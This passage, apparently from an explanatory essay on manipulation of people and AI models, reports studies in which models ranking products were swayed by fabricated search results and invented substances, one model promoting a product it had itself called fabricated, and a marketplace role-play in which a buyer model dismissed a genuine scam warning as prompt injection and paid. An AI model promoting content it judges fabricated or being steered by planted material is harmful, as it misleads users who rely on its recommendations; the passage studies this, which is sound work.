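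When the researchers asked directly whether the substance and the search result were real, most of the models almost always called them fake, but they almost never said so while ranking the products. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the possibility of manipulation in at most 10% of its explanations, and in one of them it called the search result fabricated but still promoted the product.

The models may not have known all along that the invented terms were fake. Davidson and colleagues also asked them to rate how real some genuine terms were. The models easily distinguished established terms from invented ones, but when the genuine term dated from February 2026 or later, they rated it as more real than an invented one only 56% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A direct question may therefore have made them suspicious of anything unfamiliar, including real terms. A model that separates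 new terms from invented ones this poorly hasn't clearly understood that blizyester is a fake, and it can't solve the problem by distrusting every new word.

People also do better when asked about a trick, because being asked suggests that something may be wrong. Nearly all the nurses and students who only read about Hofling's telephone call said they would refuse the order, and most of the volunteers who had texted a chatbot could identify it once they knew there was one. People and models therefore hardly differ in this respect, and in both the improvement is better evidence about judgment and circumstances than about understanding.

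*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes an online marketplace where one copy of a model plays a fraudulent seller and another plays the buyer. In one conversation between two copies of Meta's Muse, the seller dropped its role and warned the buyer not to pay before receiving the item, because asking for upfront payment is a common scam pattern. The buyer decided that the warning was a prompt injection and gave priority to its own instructions to act as a buyer. The seller went back to the scam, and the buyer paid.

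Buyers played by Muse reasoned about warnings this way in 35 conversations, and those played by Kimi, a Chinese model, in five. Muse clearly had the knowledge needed to recognise the scam, since it had written the warning. As the buyer, it misjudged whom to trust, apparently because of a habit that normally protects models from planted instructions. But the buyer also knew that it was playing a part. Like the volunteers who reached for acid in Orne and Evans's laboratory, it may have gone ahead because the exercise seemed to require it.
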